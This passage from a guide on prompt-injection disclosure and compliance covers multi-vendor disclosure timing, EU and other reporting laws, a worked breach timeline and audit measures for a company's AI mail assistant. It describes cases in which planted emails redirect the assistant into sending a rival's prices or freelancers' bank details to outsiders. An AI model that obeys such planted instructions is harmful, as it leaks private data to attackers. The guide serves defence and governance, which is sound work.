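Not publishing a flaw does the most harm when customers run the software themselves. Companies that build an agent into their GitHub projects often pin it to one version, as they should, but a company that never hears about a flaw will stay on the flawed version. With a hosted service, the vendor can repair the software for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot, so customers who aren't told mainly lose the chance to look for theft that happened before the repair.

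One good reason for vendors to withhold details is that a working injection may also succeed against other companies' products. They can leave out the attacker's text and still publish its effect, the affected versions, the dates and the signs of an attack to search for.

### Flaws that many vendors share

An attack text that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a researcher may have to tell a dozen companies at once. Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, is a useful precedent, though it is not a prompt injection. It lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of a user's conversation with a chatbot from the size and timing of the encrypted data packets. The researchers demonstrated the attack on 28 models from many providers and reported it to the companies before publishing.

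Companies responded unevenly. On publication, the researchers listed OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI as having deployed protections. None of the three countermeasures the researchers tested protected users completely. Waiting for every company to finish would have delayed publication indefinitely. Publishing let users move to a provider that had acted or avoid sensitive subjects on networks they did not trust.

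A researcher whose injection works on several models can follow the same course. Every affected company should get the report on the same day, with the same publication date, because the first company to release a fix may reveal the attack to people who could use it against the others. A company that has not replied by that date should not be able to delay the others. The shared form that Longpre and colleagues propose would make the reports easier to send, but someone would still have to answer questions from all the recipients and hold them to the publication date.

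### Agreeing a date when no full repair exists

Researchers and vendors usually agree to publish details of an ordinary security flaw once a fix is released. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so a company that insisted on one could delay publication indefinitely. The publication date should instead depend on containment, because publishing adds little risk for the company's own users once it has closed the route that led to the harm.

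The published cases suggest how long to wait after that before explaining the attack. Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot, on the day of Microsoft's notice, because the fix was already protecting every customer. Microsoft waited 58 days between its record of the Semantic Kernel search flaw and the article that explained the attack, which gave customers time to update. The mail assistant is closer to Copilot, because the company can change every copy itself.

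The researcher who sent the false bank notice wants to write about it. The response lead can propose this agreement:

- Publication is 90 days after her report, or earlier if the company has ended the confirmation exemption and rerun the variants.
- The company may ask once for more time, and has to name the unfinished step and its date.
- On the agreed day, the company publishes what an attacker could do, the dates of the vulnerable window, what it changed and what can still happen.
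- She may publish everything except the exact text, which she holds back until the model provider has had 90 days of its own.

She may refuse the last condition, and the company should not punish her for it. Her text worked about 10% of the time on a model that many other companies rent, and some of them may let their assistants write to colleagues without confirmation.

The contractor does not want an article, but the company should still tell her what went wrong, what it changed, and that she should delete the rival's prices. It should also contact the rival before she does.

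## Laws and standards the process has to satisfy

In the contractor's case, the company chose whom to tell about the leak and when. For some leaks, the law specifies this, depending on what leaked and whether the company sells the assistant or only uses it. None of the EU laws below uses the term "prompt injection", so a company has to work out whether an injection fits a broader term such as "vulnerability", "serious incident" or "personal data breach".

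| Instrument | Whom it binds | From | Task it touches | Names prompt injection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 | Notification | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | The same manufacturers | 11 December 2027 | Testing, reporting channel | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 on cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Testing | No |
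| EU AI Act, Article 73 on serious incidents | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Formally 2 August 2026 | Notification | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | 25 May 2018 | Notification | No |
| UK AI security code and the ETSI standard | Nobody; voluntary | 2025 | Roles, testing, reporting channel | Yes, as a reason for the rules |
| NIST control overlays | Nobody; voluntary and unfinished | No date set | Roles, testing | Not yet |
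| ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 | Nobody; voluntary | 2018 and 2019 | Reporting channel, triage, repair | No |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers "products with digital elements". The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists apps, computer programs and devices such as baby monitors as examples. The Act applies to manufacturers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. It does not apply to the company while the mail assistant is an internal tool, but it would if the company sold the assistant as an app that customers install. A service that customers use only through a website mostly falls outside the Act.

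Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event, actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting Platform* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event,
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware,
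- a final report, due 14 days after a corrective measure is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

The manufacturer submits each report once through ENISA's online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

According to *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?*, a blog post by the vendor Scandog, a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker used it against a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates an injection on the company's test mailbox has permission and no malicious intent, so her report does not start the reporting period. TechTarget adds that manufacturers need not report flaws that they patch before anyone exploits them.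 Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak or SearchLeak, so by its account neither would have been reportable as an exploited vulnerability, although both were serious.

The cleaning contractor's case is harder to classify because the assistant gave her a rival's prices although she was not an attacker. TechTarget counts events that compromise sensitive data as severe incidents, so a manufacturer whose product did this at a customer's office might have to report it even though nobody had exploited anything. The manufacturer should get legal advice on such cases before it sells the product, because 24 hours is too short to get it afterwards.

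The EU Cyber Resilience Act's rule on final reports suits prompt injection fairly well. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the 14-day deadline starts when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available. A manufacturer therefore does not have to wait for a complete repair, which may never exist. An update that stops the assistant from writing to outsiders would probably count. The 14 days may then run out before the engineers finish the permanent repair, so the final report should state what an attacker can still do.

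A customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting deadline, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, which advises manufacturers to define what counts as becoming aware of an attack and who decides. The duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but it does not require searching old products for past attacks. For now, this gives manufacturers a slight incentive to remain unaware of attacks, since one that keeps no logs and publishes no contact address will have less to report.

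The duties that apply from 11 December 2027 close part of that gap. Manufacturers will need a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a contact address for reports, and regular security tests. They will also have to tell the maintainer of a component about any flaw they find in it, though it is unclear whether a rented model that runs on someone else's server counts as a component. *Policy Pulse* told manufacturers they needed a documented disclosure policy before 11 September 2026, but the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists only reporting duties from that date. Having the policy early is still sensible.

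According to Mondaq, products on the market before December 2027 have to meet the later duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Giving the mail assistant a new sending tool might count as a substantial modification. The company should add possible substantial modifications to the list of changes that reopen a review.

### The AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and inputs designed to cause model errors. A planted email that redirects an assistant easily fits the article's general wording, so providers of high-risk systems should test for injection before launch.

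The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which National Law Review says include employment, education and credit assessment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

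The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change significantly.

The mail assistant is not high-risk when it summarises messages for the facilities department. It probably would be if the human resources department used it to filter job applications. The company would then have the duties of a provider, which the Act defines as anyone who builds an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for internal use. The intake form should include a question about what decisions people make with a system's output, because its access and permissions would look the same in both departments.

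Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limits are shorter for deaths and for major disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which might cover a leak of job applicants' files. Reports normally go to a national authority, but if one company developed both the model and the system, they go to the Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions.

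The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and the law firm Steptoe notes that duties the Omnibus does not address keep their original dates. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until then.

Two other parts of the Act matter sooner. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level. For the mail assistant, a sensible measure would be to show employees how a stranger's email can distort a summary.

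The other part concerns jailbreaks. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits providers from supplying systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless reasonable safeguards are in place. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, those safeguards should correct "observed or reported misuse", including ways around the safeguards. An image generator's provider would struggle to show that it had complied if it refused to read reports of such jailbreaks. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a response to outside reports, but it would rarely apply to an assistant that only writes text.

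### When personal data leaks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the mail assistant in either form if the company or its customers are subject to EU data protection law. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. A company that only processes the data for someone else must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay.

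Whether the law requires notice of a leak depends more on the type of data than on the company's own severity rating. The company rated the leak of a rival's prices as critical, but the GDPR would not require notice if the file contained no information about individuals. A leak of one freelancer's bank details might require two notices. Supplier contracts may require notice of a price leak even where the law does not.

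These rules may soon change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents EU governments, backed giving organisations 96 hours to notify authorities of a breach, and requiring this only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. This is a negotiating position, so the company should keep working to the current 72-hour limit.

One injection may also fall under several laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists three that already require incident reports: the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive on network security and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms. The Commission proposed a single entry point for these reports, while the Council prefers one per country, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting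 rules*. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the Commission's single entry point to have limited impact, because some duties would stay outside it and regulators in several countries could still pursue a company over the same facts.

### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, the CIRCIA law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. As of May 2026, the government had not yet published the final rule, which *Policy Pulse* expected to cover more than 300,000 organisations. A hospital or power company that runs a mail assistant should check whether the rule now applies.

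Computer misuse laws affect whether outsiders report flaws at all. According to *Policy Pulse*, UK campaigners for reform complain that Britain, unlike the United States and some other countries, does not protect security researchers. Britain has no statutory defence for them, but the American protection is also limited. It rests on a 2022 Department of Justice policy about whom to prosecute, which does not bind courts or stop private lawsuits. A company's safe harbour therefore matters in both countries.

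### Voluntary standards

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software, although most of its requirements are general. It assigns each requirement to developers, system operators or other named groups, which helps with dividing up responsibility. The company in the example is both a developer and an operator because it built the assistant and runs it. The requirements include keeping an inventory, testing before deployment and publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and has since issued a version as a European Standard.

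NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned uses, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. Older documents call the project COSAiS because NIST renamed it in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project has published only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an outline, in January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, so it is of little use for a mail assistant.

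According to the project page, the overlays will draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which covers prompt injection at length, though the page itself does not mention prompt injection. In a blog post for the company Pellera, Abaya lists prompt injection among the threats that the assistant overlay should reduce. NIST lets organisations use only the suggestions that apply to them, so a company that claims to follow the overlays should state which controls it uses.

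ISO/IEC 29147 covers how an organisation receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs flaws internally. Both date from before Willison named prompt injection in 2022. The company can follow their sequence of steps for the mail assistant, but it has to add its own rules for attacks that succeed only occasionally and for repairs that reduce a risk without removing it.

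### The clock for one exploited injection

Suppose an attacker takes over the mailbox of a photography agency on the approved list of recipients and sends the marketing department an email with a planted instruction. The assistant replies with a file of freelancers' names, home addresses and bank details. The agency notices and reports it to the company at 17:00 on Friday 5 February 2027. By 18:00 the response lead has found the message in the mail log, and the operations lead has switched off the sending tool.

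In the alternative case, the company sells the assistant as an app in the EU, and the same attack hits a customer, who reports it to the company at the same time. By 18:00 the attack has been confirmed from the customer's log.

| Time | Internal tool | Product sold in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 5 February, 18:00 | GDPR clock starts | CRA clock starts for the company; the customer has its own GDPR clock |
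| Saturday 6 February, 18:00 | Nothing due | Early warning due |
| Monday 8 February, 18:00 | Notice to the data protection authority due | Fuller notification due |
| Wednesday 10 February | Nothing due | An update that holds all outside mail for confirmation becomes available |
| Wednesday 24 February | Nothing due | Final report due |

In both cases, the freelancers should be told quickly because a criminal has their bank details. The company must tell them if it runs the assistant, and the customer must do so if the assistant is a product. As a manufacturer, the company must also inform affected users of the app, and other customers where appropriate.

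The table assumes that the company became aware at 18:00, when the log confirmed the theft. Regulators generally treat an organisation as aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened, which leaves time for a short check. If nobody had opened the mailbox until Monday morning, an authority could argue that the deadlines ran from Friday. The company's promise to acknowledge reports within two working days is too slow because it would allow a reply on Tuesday, after the GDPR notice for the internal tool and the first two CRA reports for the product were due.

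Whether the company uses the assistant or sells it, someone has to check the mailbox for leaks every day, including weekends. A company that sells it also needs someone on call who is authorised to submit an early warning without waiting for a meeting. That person does not need to know why the attack worked, since manufacturers update their notifications as their investigations advance, according to Commission guidance quoted by TechTarget. They also do not need to reproduce the attack, because the log is enough evidence.

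The company should identify the correct CSIRT in advance. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) explains that this is the one in the country where the manufacturer mainly makes its product security decisions, which is more likely to be at an engineering site than at headquarters. A report to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, and the company would then have to resubmit it with the deadline approaching.

### Evidence an auditor can check

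A policy shows only what a company intended, so an auditor also needs records made as the work was done and a way to test them that the team cannot prepare for.

| Task | Record | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned roles | Responsibility table and the owner named in each inventory entry | Phone three owners and ask who can switch off their system tonight |
| Inventory | List of AI systems | Compare it with the credentials issued and the model provider's bill |
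| Pre-launch testing | Report with model version, dates, number of tries and transcripts | Rerun ten of the attacks on the same version |
| Launch approval | Signed decision record | Compare its date with the first tool call in the logs |
| Reporting channel | Published policy and contact address | Send an invented report |
| Triage and repair | Tickets with times, ratings and reasons | Try to reproduce five reports that the team closed as invalid |
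| Notification | Time of awareness, the person who decided, and the reason | Look in the complaints mailbox for leaks that are not in the register |

The GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those too minor to report, so the notification record should include decisions not to notify. An empty record at a company with several AI agents is therefore somewhat suspicious.

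Comparing the inventory with the provider's bill is probably the most useful test, because the finance department keeps the bill and has no reason to hide a system. The comparison can reveal a pilot that nobody registered, but it will not find employees who use an outside assistant with their own accounts.

### Measures that show whether the process works

Companies will want a few numbers to follow from one quarter to the next. All of them can improve while security gets worse.

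The share of AI systems reviewed depends on how many systems the company knows about. If it has registered 40 systems and reviewed 38, the share is 95%. If it then finds another 20 on the provider's bill, the share falls to 63%. A team can also raise the share by reviewing the easiest systems first. The company should report the share separately for systems with all three of Meta's properties, and give the number of unregistered systems found that quarter.

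The median time to triage looks good when most reports are worthless. If staff reject 18 AI-written reports within an hour each but take nine and 12 days to rate two real leaks, the median is under an hour. Staff can also shorten the time by closing difficult reports as "could not reproduce". The slowest triage time for a confirmed leak and the number of closed reports that staff later had to reopen are more informative.

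The number of flaws found after launch is the hardest to interpret. Zero may mean that the assistant is safe, that nobody is looking, or that the contact address is wrong. A rise is a good result when it comes from opening the company's test mailbox to researchers, as it will. Small counts also vary by chance. If seven flaws were found over two half-years with the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as two and five would happen about 45% of the time. The company should publish the number alongside the effort behind it, such as the number of active researchers and the hours its own testers spent.

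Recording who found each flaw also helps show whether the pre-launch tests are strong enough. If outsiders keep finding attacks that the testers could have found with the same access, the tests are too weak, even if many systems have passed them. A low share of outside discoveries is reassuring only if outsiders are making a serious effort to find flaws.

The company can measure the process more directly by sending its invented test report every quarter and timing how long it takes to reach someone who would have to notify an authority. Staff may learn to recognise the drills, so someone outside the response team should write them, and some should arrive as vague complaints to the facilities department.
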